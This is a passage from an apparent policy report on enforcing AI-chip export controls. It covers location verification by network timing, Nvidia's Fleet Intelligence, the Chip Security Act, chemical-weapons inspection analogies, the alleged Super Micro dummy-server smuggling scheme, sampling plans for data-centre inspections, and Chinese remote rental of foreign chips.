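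Putting servers close to the chips helps, but *AI compute governance* warns that this could be prohibitively difficult in places prone to smuggling, where a local operator might be dishonest. Still, the number of servers needed looks manageable. Fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide, according to research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. If each cost $10,000 a year to run, running the whole network for a year would cost about as much as five B300 servers have sold for in China.

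Published accuracy figures vary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for making such checks compulsory, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km) with a dozen or more servers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes a figure of about 20 miles (32 km) to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), but took it from Tech Times. The two figures don't conflict, because 20 miles is a best case. Since that figure is also third-hand, designing a rule around it would be unwise. Either level of accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart.

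*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers who compared timing with other ways to check a chip's location. They asked whether physical inspections, inspections by video or mail, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing passed all four tests. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in all of them. This is a strong result for a model, but it depends on assumptions about costs and cheating that nobody has tested on a real fleet. Feldgoise says that timing has serious limitations and recommends inspections as a follow-up.

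### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which customers install on their servers to keep track of their chips, already does part of this. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as free, open-source software that shows where a company's chips are, monitors their health, and checks their integrity cryptographically. According to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, the software estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and an Nvidia official compares its precision to that of other internet-based services.

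On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It said the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it covers over 100,000 data-centre chips. NVIDIA did not say in the announcement when the requirement would begin or what would happen to a neocloud that refused.

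The coverage is small so far, since Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports attestation in the tool only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The B300s in the Keelung case would qualify because they are Blackwell chips, but the A100s in the Tampa case and the H100s in the Houston case would not. For the H100, the limit seems to be in the tool rather than the chip, because Transformer reports that developers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s.

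The requirement would have applied to Megaspeed but not to Janford Realtor or Hao Global, which were American companies. A smuggler also wouldn't voluntarily install the software after taking a server to China. The tool can therefore catch smuggling mainly through missing reports, and someone has to know which chips should be reporting. A chip registry could provide a list of those chips, or Nvidia could compile one from its sales records.

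Neoclouds may readily accept the tool if it helps them get hardware. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, complained to Martin that the new licensing rules were time-consuming for honest customers, but said his company would certainly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped get orders approved. BIS could encourage use of the tool by deciding faster on applications from buyers whose existing chips report regularly.

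### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn location checks from one company's condition of sale into a legal requirement for exports. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and it has supporters in both parties. The bill does not prescribe a single technology. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three options: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, and location signals from the chip. An attestation here is a company's statement about where its chips are, which resembles an end-use certificate and is unrelated to cryptographic attestation.

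Which of these options the Commerce Department accepts would matter more than whether the Act passes. If the department accepted a company's word, the Act would add little to the promises buyers already make. CSET's researchers recommend that BIS accept any method that meets their four tests, which for now only inspections and timing do.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the deadlines in the original bill with those in the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the text at length, and the quoted text shows how far the committee relaxed the schedule.

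| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Companies must report chips whose location they cannot confirm | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce completes a study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms it considers appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, up to two years after the study |

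If the March text became law in December 2026, the basic requirement might not take effect until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might arrive around the end of 2030 or not at all. These are outer limits, so Commerce could move faster. The basic requirement also applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", so companies could argue that a particular chip cannot comply.

The Act is not yet law. Its supporters want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reviewed the versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip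 measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include it. As of 4 December, however, the leaders had not released the final text. Faisal describes the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text treats these as alternatives, companies could choose inventory software, which CSET's researchers did not consider secure enough.

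The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects to this route through Congress because it limits debate on the proposal. The objection has some merit, since few members would vote down a whole defence budget over one technical provision. But the provision has been public for eighteen months, and the softer deadlines suggest that lawmakers listened to industry.

### Spoofing, silent chips and old chips

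A cheat who cannot shorten the delay can try to have another device answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key. A small computer in Singapore could then use the key to sign replies while the chip worked in China, and the reply times would match those of a chip in Singapore.

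The two researchers propose identifying a chip by small differences in how its hardware behaves, which are harder to copy than a key. In small-scale tests, their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy. Distinguishing among a million chips of the same model is much harder than distinguishing among a few, so the method needs a larger trial before anyone relies on it.

The threat from spoofing depends on who is cheating. A smuggler has to repeat the extraction for every chip, and an attack that destroys the chip leaves nothing to sell. But the sums alleged in the Keelung case were so large that an attack costing $1,000 per chip would barely reduce the profit if it left the chip working. A government can pay far more and needs to succeed only often enough to equip one cluster. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that verification hardware should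 aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals. The March text of the Chip Security Act moves in this direction by requiring companies to report evidence of tampering as well as chips they can't locate.

A chip that sends no reply is a more common problem. It may be in China, but it may also be broken, in a warehouse or switched off for the night. If one per cent of 100,000 chips are off during a weekly check, about 1,000 will fail to reply even if every owner is honest. If outages were independent from one week to the next, only about ten chips would miss two checks in a row. The real number would probably be higher, since a chip sent for repair may be off for weeks, but repeated checks would still shorten the list considerably.

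Smuggled chips would also tend to disappear in groups. The second Keelung transaction involved 64 servers, or 512 chips, and none of them would have replied from Taiwan. An investigator should find that pattern easier to notice than a few hundred scattered failures. The pattern would have appeared only after the servers had left, but noticing it might have stopped the third shipment.

Remote checks can't locate chips that have no power, such as the boxed H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Some buyers also keep their chips offline, for example to protect military or medical data. In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, suggests that these owners could use periodic on-site audits instead. Audits work for a few sensitive sites, but if any owner could stay offline and wait for an auditor, smugglers would do the same. Owners should therefore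 have to apply for the exemption before they buy.

Chips too old to sign a message would also need inspections. The March text covers chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country after the rule takes effect, so a server already installed in Malaysia would apparently come under the rule only when its owner sold or moved it. Millions of existing chips would therefore stay outside the system for years, as they might with a new registry.

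### Privacy and back doors

A timing check reveals that a particular chip is switched on and roughly where it is, without requiring access to the customer's data or software. This information can still be sensitive when someone collects it for every chip a company owns, because it shows when the company expands and into which countries. Being accurate only to within 60 miles is an advantage here, because the check can confirm which country a chip is in without revealing the building.

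Fleet Intelligence collects more data than the location check needs, because customers also use it to monitor machine health. A narrower tool for export control could leave that data out. CAIS Action Fund emphasises that under the bill companies, not the government, would have to prove where their chips are. But Rehman notes that the March text would also let Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. The record would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, so Congress would have to weigh its usefulness against the damage from a leak.

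Chinese officials have raised a different concern about back doors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to get into a system. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any, and argued publicly against adding back doors or kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely.

CAIS Action Fund answers that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", but the passage it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that impair a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area). The passage keeps the government from using this law to demand a kill switch but does not stop a company from building one.

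Signing a number does not give anyone control over the chip, but a foreign buyer cannot easily confirm that the firmware (the permanent software inside the chip) does nothing else. Nvidia has published the code of Fleet Intelligence, so customers can examine the part they install, but not everything underneath it. R Street makes a related criticism when it calls the Act a way of "building an attack surface", meaning that new functions give hackers new places to try to break in. A small, public protocol that outside researchers can test would reduce this risk, though it probably would not satisfy a government that distrusts American hardware in general.

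Later proposals may make such buyers more suspicious. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that he plans stricter legislation in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip could not connect until someone verified the licence. That would go well beyond checking location and give a licensing authority some control over whether the chip runs.

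### Can the industry do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so he has an interest in presenting it as practical.

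Nvidia's conduct since then is better evidence than either statement. A company would be unlikely to make a location tool compulsory for its customers if it thought the basic idea infeasible. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer quoted by AI Frontiers, thinks Nvidia could, without much work, release a firmware update that lets its chips communicate with landmark servers.

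The association still has a point about the word "untested", because a tool that helps cooperative customers find their own servers has not had to withstand people who profit from faking locations. The association also represents companies whose chips may lack the necessary security features. Congress could address both problems by requiring a public trial in which hired attackers try to fake the location of real chips. A year is long enough for such a trial, and Commerce could use the results to judge how much weight a confirmed location deserves.

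### What a confirmed location leaves unknown

If the system worked perfectly and every exported chip replied from a permitted country, an export officer would know that nobody had smuggled the hardware to China. But the chips' locations would not show who was using or controlling them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be running services for an American company or might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

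Location checks are still useful because they directly address smuggling, which is a large problem in its own right. In Megaspeed's case, they could have done much to establish whether the 50,000 unaccounted-for processors were in Singapore, Malaysia or China, but not who was paying to use the company's other processors.

Assurance requires even more than knowing where chips are. If the United States and China agreed to declare large training runs, each would expect the other to have many chips at home, so finding them there would not show whether either country was complying. A verifier would need to know how the owner had connected the chips and what they were computing. Timing also would not reveal remote use, because the landmark server measures only its own exchange with the chip. A chip in Malaysia can reply to the server within a millisecond while a customer in Shanghai uses it over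 a separate connection.

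## Inspecting data centres

A remote location check works only while a chip has power and a network connection, and someone who has copied the chip's key may be able to fake the reply. An inspector on site can check whether the server is there, works and matches the records. The OPCW has inspected chemical plants since 1997. So far, AI servers have had only sellers' audits and visits by American export officers, and prosecutors in a $2.5 billion smuggling case say the defendants staged fake servers for both.

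### A visit to a chemical plant

The CWC's Verification Annex sets different terms for each kind of site. Inspectors visit Schedule 1 facilities most often and choose Schedule 2 sites mainly by risk. They pick most other sites by a weighted random draw. The Schedule 1 notice period in the table comes from US rules implementing the treaty.

| Category | Minimum notice | Normal limit on the visit |
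|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before inspectors enter the country; 72 hours for a first visit | Set in an agreement for each facility |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before they reach the site | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours |
| Other chemical production facilities | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours |

The inspectors work for the OPCW, and officials from the host government escort them. A government can reject a particular inspector in advance, but not after the OPCW has announced a visit.

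Plant staff begin the visit with a briefing, limited to three hours, on the layout, processes and safety rules. The inspectors then compare the declaration with production logs, stock records and shipping papers, looking for signs that the plant made more than it declared or that some of its output is missing. They also tour the plant to check whether the pipes, reactors and storage tanks suit the declared process. A plant that says it makes a mild solvent should not need equipment built for highly corrosive or poisonous chemicals.

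Inspectors may also ask for samples. Plant staff normally take them while the inspectors watch, and the inspectors analyse them on site if they can. If a sample has to leave the site, at least two approved laboratories test it.

Before leaving, the inspectors go over their preliminary findings with the plant and the government and give them a written copy. The inspectors then have ten days to write a factual report. The government can add comments, and the final version goes to the OPCW's head within 30 days of the visit.

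### Protecting trade secrets

A company can let inspectors in without showing them everything. This is called managed access, and the treaty sets out its rules most fully for challenge inspections. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of rooms at random instead of entering them all. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

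If inspectors choose a few rooms at random, most of the site stays private, but a cheat cannot predict which rooms they will check. Limiting the analysis also protects confidential information. The OPCW can set its instruments to report only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, so inspectors can find a nerve agent precursor without learning the recipe of a commercial product.

Confidentiality rules cover the information that inspectors take away. The OPCW sorts sensitive information into three levels of protection and gives staff access only to what their work requires. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. These rules could carry over to data centres with little change, but the right to log off computers could not, because a chip has to be running to prove its identity.

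### What 200 visits found

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024. It had made 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, before the pandemic cut the number to about 80. Dividing the number of sites open to inspection by the number visited gives the average gap between visits at the 2024 rate:

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Visited in 2024 | Share visited | Average gap | Inspector days per visit |
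|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 years | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 37 years | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 32 years | 8 |

Only six of the 200 inspections used sampling. Even in 2015 and 2016, the busiest years of the past decade, the figure was 11. Most inspections therefore rely on records, interviews and what inspectors can see, although a cheat would find a chemical sample harder to explain away than any other evidence.

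The inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in 2024, but 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention. The most common result was a request to improve the declaration. This record would look much the same whether nobody was misusing declared plants or inspectors were missing the misuse.

The deterrent effect of such rare visits depends on how long the cheating lasts and how much the cheat would lose if exposed. If inspectors choose among the 4,441 other plants at random, each has a 3.1 per cent chance of a visit in a year and a 9 per cent chance over three years. If inspectors would notice an illegal operation half the time, a cheat who ran one for three years would face a 4.5 per cent risk of discovery. That risk would deter the cheat only if exposure meant losing more than 22 times what the operation was worth.

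A government might well expect to lose that much, since it could face sanctions and lose the advantage of surprise. The risk also grows with the size of the programme. If the government used ten declared plants, inspectors would have a 27 per cent chance of visiting at least one of them each year. A company manager who expects only a fine, however, might take the risk.

Two features of the system weaken the deterrent. The OPCW's random draw is less likely to pick a site that inspectors have already visited, so a plant that has just passed can expect a long wait before its next inspection. The treaty also caps visits to Schedule 3 and other plants at a combined 20 a year in each country. In a country with 1,000 such plants, inspectors can reach at most 2 per cent of them in a year.

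The visits probably help most by deterring governments from cheating at declared plants. A government that wants to make weapons must then build a secret site or hide the work at a military base, without the cover of a legitimate business. Routine inspectors have no right to visit such places, so the treaty needs another way to inspect them.

### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection can cover any site, declared or not, and the inspected government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty.

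The host cannot refuse the inspection, but it can negotiate over the boundary of the site and take up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country to let it in. With the minimum notice, entry can therefore come as late as five days after the warning. In the meantime, first the host and then the inspectors monitor traffic leaving the site. The inspectors can stay for 84 hours, and the host may use managed access throughout.

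No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of violating the treaty. A government that asks for an inspection risks revealing what its spies know, and it will be embarrassed if the team finds nothing. The accused government may respond by asking to visit one of the accuser's military sites. If the Executive Council decides the request was an abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay part of the cost.

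Governments also have less confrontational options. They can ask each other for clarification, or ask the OPCW for technical help after an attack, as Britain did over the Salisbury poisoning. In Syria, the OPCW used special missions instead. In 2016, its Executive Council ordered inspections twice a year at two sites of Syria's main military research centre, with access to every room. Inspectors had completed 11 rounds by November 2024. In 2022, they noticed a dual-use chemical at the centre, and two years later the Syrian government had given them no new information about where it came from or what it was for.

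Defenders of the challenge procedure can argue that it deters violations even if nobody uses it, because a government planning a secret factory has to assume that inspectors could arrive within days. Nobody can disprove this, because successful deterrence would leave no evidence.

The alternative explanation, that governments think the procedure's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, fits the record better. Governments have made accusations for years without requesting an inspection, whereas if deterrence were the whole explanation, they would have few serious suspicions left to pursue. Disuse also makes a first request harder, since everyone would see it as extraordinary. The OPCW still trains for such an inspection, and in 2024 its inspectors practised reconnaissance, negotiation and interviewing witnesses.

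The procedure might suit AI chips better than chemicals. Five days is enough to clean a small laboratory, but not to remove a 20-megawatt cluster with its cables, transformers and cooling plant unnoticed. However, an operator could take only minutes to delete records of what the chips had computed, so inspectors would be much better able to find hardware than to establish how someone had used it.

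An AI agreement could make inspection requests less accusatory by giving each party a small annual quota of visits to undeclared sites, with no need to state a suspicion. European governments have long used such quotas to inspect one another's military areas under the Vienna Document, a set of rules on military openness. If each side used its quota every year, a visit prompted by secret intelligence would look like any other.

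### The Super Micro servers

The Super Micro case shows what can go wrong even when inspectors reach the right address. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Steven Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* says an unnamed Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the end user. Prosecutors say the defendants had many of the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

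Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang helped produce false leases showing that the buyer had enough data-centre space. For an audit in late 2024, he allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's own staff.

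A stricter audit followed in August 2025. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips* that Sun and Chang allegedly prepared by filling the buyer's warehouses with dummy servers, non-working copies in Super Micro boxes. Sun allegedly expected to need about 100 people, as well as forklift operators, catered meals and a shuttle bus to the hotel. Gerut puts the number of dummies in the hundreds, while the Department of Justice says there were thousands.

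During the audit, the compliance worker was allegedly "enjoying entertainment" elsewhere at the buyer's expense. KION, a Californian broadcaster, reports that Sun allegedly sent him photographs and videos of the staged servers. Sun then told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw allegedly replied, "That's spectacular!", and placed new orders within days.

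In December 2025 BIS sent an officer to check the purchases. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker brought out some of the same dummies and used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, while security cameras recorded them. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* dates the recording to 18 December, the day before the inspection. Sun allegedly introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from the buyer's law firm and answered questions.

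Sun pleaded guilty in a Manhattan court on 8 October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report that cites the court docket. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November and reports that it requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. His plea does not establish every detail in the indictment or bind the other two men.

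| Claim | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sun joined conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice | Admitted in his guilty plea, as China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports |
| Dummy servers replaced real ones at the August audit and the December check | Allegation, supported by photographs and camera images that prosecutors published |
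| Liaw directed the scheme | Allegation; he pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) |
| Chang arranged a friendly auditor and false leases | Allegation; he has not appeared in court, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* |

Super Micro is not a defendant. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that an investigation led by the company's independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company had also cleared its management in 2024, after a review of 11 export transactions found no evidence of diversion. If the indictment is right, the diversion was already under way by then. The reviewers may have picked transactions unrelated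 to the scheme, or believed false papers.

If the allegations are true, an auditor could have been suspicious without opening a box. At eight chips per server, 2,107 servers would hold almost 17,000 chips. The buyer would have lost about $370,000 a day by leaving them in warehouses, based on the $22 per chip per day worked out earlier. Running them would have taken roughly 24 megawatts, which the auditor could have compared with the power available at the leased sites.

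### How many servers to test

An auditor does not need to test every server to find a large fraud. If a share *f* of the stock is fake and an inspector tests *n* items chosen at random, then

chance of finding at least one fake = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of the stock is fake, each test has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a genuine item. The chance that 300 tests all do so is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. If half the stock is fake, five tests are enough, because the chance that all five items are genuine is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent.

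| Share of stock that is fake | Random tests needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the stock hardly affects how many chips an inspector must test, as long as the stock is much larger than the sample. An inspector needs about 300 tests to detect fakes that make up 1 per cent of the stock, whether the site has 20,000 chips or two million.

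These numbers assume that every test can tell a fake from a real item. If a test recognises a fake only some of the time, with probability *d*, the formula becomes

chance of finding at least one fake = 1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)^*n*

The August audit is an extreme example. If the allegations are true, somebody counted all 2,107 units, far more than any sampling plan would require, but counting could not distinguish a working server from an empty copy, so *d* was zero and no amount of counting would have exposed the dummies. If there had been 500 dummies, switching on a dozen units chosen at random would have had about a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one.

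The inspector also has to choose machines at random. A host who can guide the inspector to a particular aisle needs only enough real servers to fill it. The inspector should therefore draw serial numbers from the chip registry before arriving, and reveal them only when asking to see those machines.

A sampling plan is useless if the inspector is absent or wants the site to pass. Super Micro's auditors worked for the company making the sale, and the buyer allegedly paid for one auditor's entertainment. Inspectors should work for someone who does not profit from the sale, travel at least in pairs and accept no hospitality. They should take their own photographs, since a host can film dummy servers instead of real ones.

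A serial number on a sticker proves little if someone can move the sticker to a dummy chip with a hair dryer. An inspector can instead request attestation from the chip, as in a remote location check, because a dummy cannot reply. A cheat might hide a small computer inside the dummy that forwards the request to a real chip in China, so the inspector should first disconnect the server from the outside network. Even without a connection, the hidden computer could still use a copied key to produce a valid signature, so the inspector can also set a calculation that only a real AI chip could finish in time.

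### Many chips or many sites

The sample should be large enough to detect a shortage that matters, such as 2,700 missing H100s, which might be enough for an advanced training run next year. At a site with 100,000 registered chips, 2.7 per cent would be missing, so about 110 tests would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. In a country with two million chips, the same shortage is 0.135 per cent, and inspectors would need about 2,200 tests for the same chance.

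Inspectors have to choose the chips for those 2,200 tests at random from the whole country. Suppose the two million chips are spread evenly over 400 data centres, and all the missing ones come from a single site. If inspectors test 110 chips at each of 20 randomly chosen sites, they have only a 5 per cent chance of visiting that site. If they draw 2,200 chips at random from the national list, they have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip.

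Sending inspectors to hundreds of sites to look at a few chips at each would be slow and expensive. Remote checks can cover many chips, and inspectors can then visit those that fail to respond. They should also visit a random sample of the chips that pass, because someone may have used a copied key to produce the response.

None of this would reveal a chip that was never in the registry. At declared sites, electricity use can again point to extra hardware. If a hall draws ten megawatts but its registered chips should need only six, inspectors can ask the operator to explain the difference. For an undeclared site, inspectors would need a lead and something like a challenge inspection.

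### A visit to a data centre

With these lessons, a routine visit could go as follows:

1. The inspecting body draws the site and the serial numbers at random, giving more weight to large sites and to those with unexplained gaps in their records.
2. It gives 24 hours' notice. From that moment no server may leave, and cameras at the loading bays record anyone who tries to move one.
3. The operator gives a short briefing with a floor plan, and names any areas it wants to protect and why.
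4. Inspectors compare the registry with repair logs, leases and electricity bills, some of which they obtain directly from the landlord and the power company.
5. They walk through the halls to see whether the racks and cooling fit the declared number of chips.
6. They test the chosen chips with their own equipment and open a few servers.
7. They leave written preliminary findings with the operator and send the test results straight to the inspecting body.

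The notice is shorter than for most chemical plants because the work needs less preparation. A data centre runs day and night, and its inventory should already be in a database. In 2024 OPCW members were discussing longer notice periods, which suggests that some find even the current ones difficult. But a dishonest host can also use the extra time, and prosecutors say staging the August audit required a workforce of about 100.

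An unannounced visit would be harder to prepare for, and would make most sense after an earlier check had failed. Cameras could provide some of the same protection at ordinary sites. In the Super Micro case, the published evidence of the alleged sticker swap came from cameras that were recording before the inspector arrived.

If each test takes five minutes, one inspector needs about 25 hours to test 300 chips, so a team of three could finish in little more than a working day. Testing could also interrupt customers' work. A large training run may use thousands of chips at once, and taking a few of them offline can stop the whole job until the operator restarts it. If 16,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, an hour's interruption costs $32,000. Inspectors could let the operator choose a convenient time within the day, or test chips between jobs, as long as the operator could not change which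 chips they tested.

Managed access would protect most of what companies want to hide. Inspectors need only a chip's identity and a pass or fail result, so their equipment could discard everything else, including customers' data. The operator could cover the cabling that shows how a cluster is connected and clear customers' names from screens. At a military site, inspectors could test chips only in a few rooms they choose at random. An adversary would still learn roughly how much hardware the site has, which some armed forces will not accept.

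### Comparison with BIS end-use checks

American officials already make some visits of this kind. They check the buyer before BIS decides on an application (a pre-licence check) and look for the goods after shipment (a post-shipment verification). The December visit in the Super Micro case was a post-shipment verification.

| | CWC routine inspection | BIS end-use check | Data-centre visit proposed here |
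|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Treaty | Consent of the buyer and usually the host government | Treaty or condition of sale |
| Choice of site | By risk or random draw | Mainly by suspicion or the terms of a licence | Random draw, plus sites with warning signs |
| Notice | 24 to 120 hours | Usually by appointment | 24 hours |
| Main evidence | Records and a tour; samples in 3% of visits | Interviews, papers, labels and sight of the goods | Signed replies from chips chosen at random |
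| Response to failure | Questions to the government, then the Executive Council | Licence refusals and blacklisting | Suspension of further deliveries, or a formal complaint under a treaty |

BIS has few people for this work. Before its recent expansion, it had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. With the help of visiting teams, they made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year, covering everything from machine tools to chips. If one check in ten had concerned AI chips, that would have been at most 150 visits a year worldwide, about as many as the OPCW makes to its lowest-priority plants. The Commerce Department has since reported more than 90 new enforcement staff, but they also investigate criminal cases and domestic exporters, so the number of foreign visits may not rise in proportion.

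American officers have no automatic right to enter a foreign data centre. In China, they need the commerce ministry's agreement, and its officials accompany them. Under a rule BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it more difficult. After another 60 days, BIS can move the buyer to the Entity List. The rule puts pressure on a buyer that wants more American chips, but has little effect on one that already has what it needs.

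BIS could make better use of its existing officers by having them select servers at random by serial number and check their signatures with a portable device. This would cost little compared with the flight to Singapore. Sellers who ship in stages could also make each delivery depend on such a test. In the Super Micro case, that might have stopped the orders that allegedly followed the August audit.

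## Checking who uses chips by remote access

An inspector can find every registered chip in its place and still miss a violation, because a forbidden customer may be using the chips from another country. Chemical inspectors have never had this problem, because a foreign plant paid to make a chemical still has to ship it to the customer, which creates customs papers and a cargo that officers can seize. A trained AI model can be sent abroad as a file. If the model has a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) and each takes up one byte, a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in under fifteen minutes.

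### Chinese customers in foreign data centres

BIS decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that export rules did not cover the supply of computing capacity, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley. A Malaysian data centre could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a company in China that could not buy them itself.

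Washington paid more attention to remote access after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a model that scored nearly as high as the latest American systems. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Within days, BIS began listing the countries where Chinese companies rent chips, although renting them was still legal.

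Some of the contracts are very large. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the main tenant for about $2.5 billion of Aolani Cloud's hardware in Malaysia. It also provides nearly 70 per cent of the business of another operator, DayOne, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The British neocloud Nscale has leasing deals worth about $3 billion with Chinese customers, including one that will let Tencent use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. The Nscale figures come from the *Financial Times*, as cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

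The total is harder to estimate. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects China's largest technology companies to lease about 4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity abroad, according to 凤凰网's *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026). *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of all data centres inside China at just over 24 gigawatts. Both figures include ordinary servers. But if only a quarter of the 4 gigawatts powered AI chips, it could run about 700,000 H100s. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025, so rental may matter as much as smuggling.

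### The rule of November 2026

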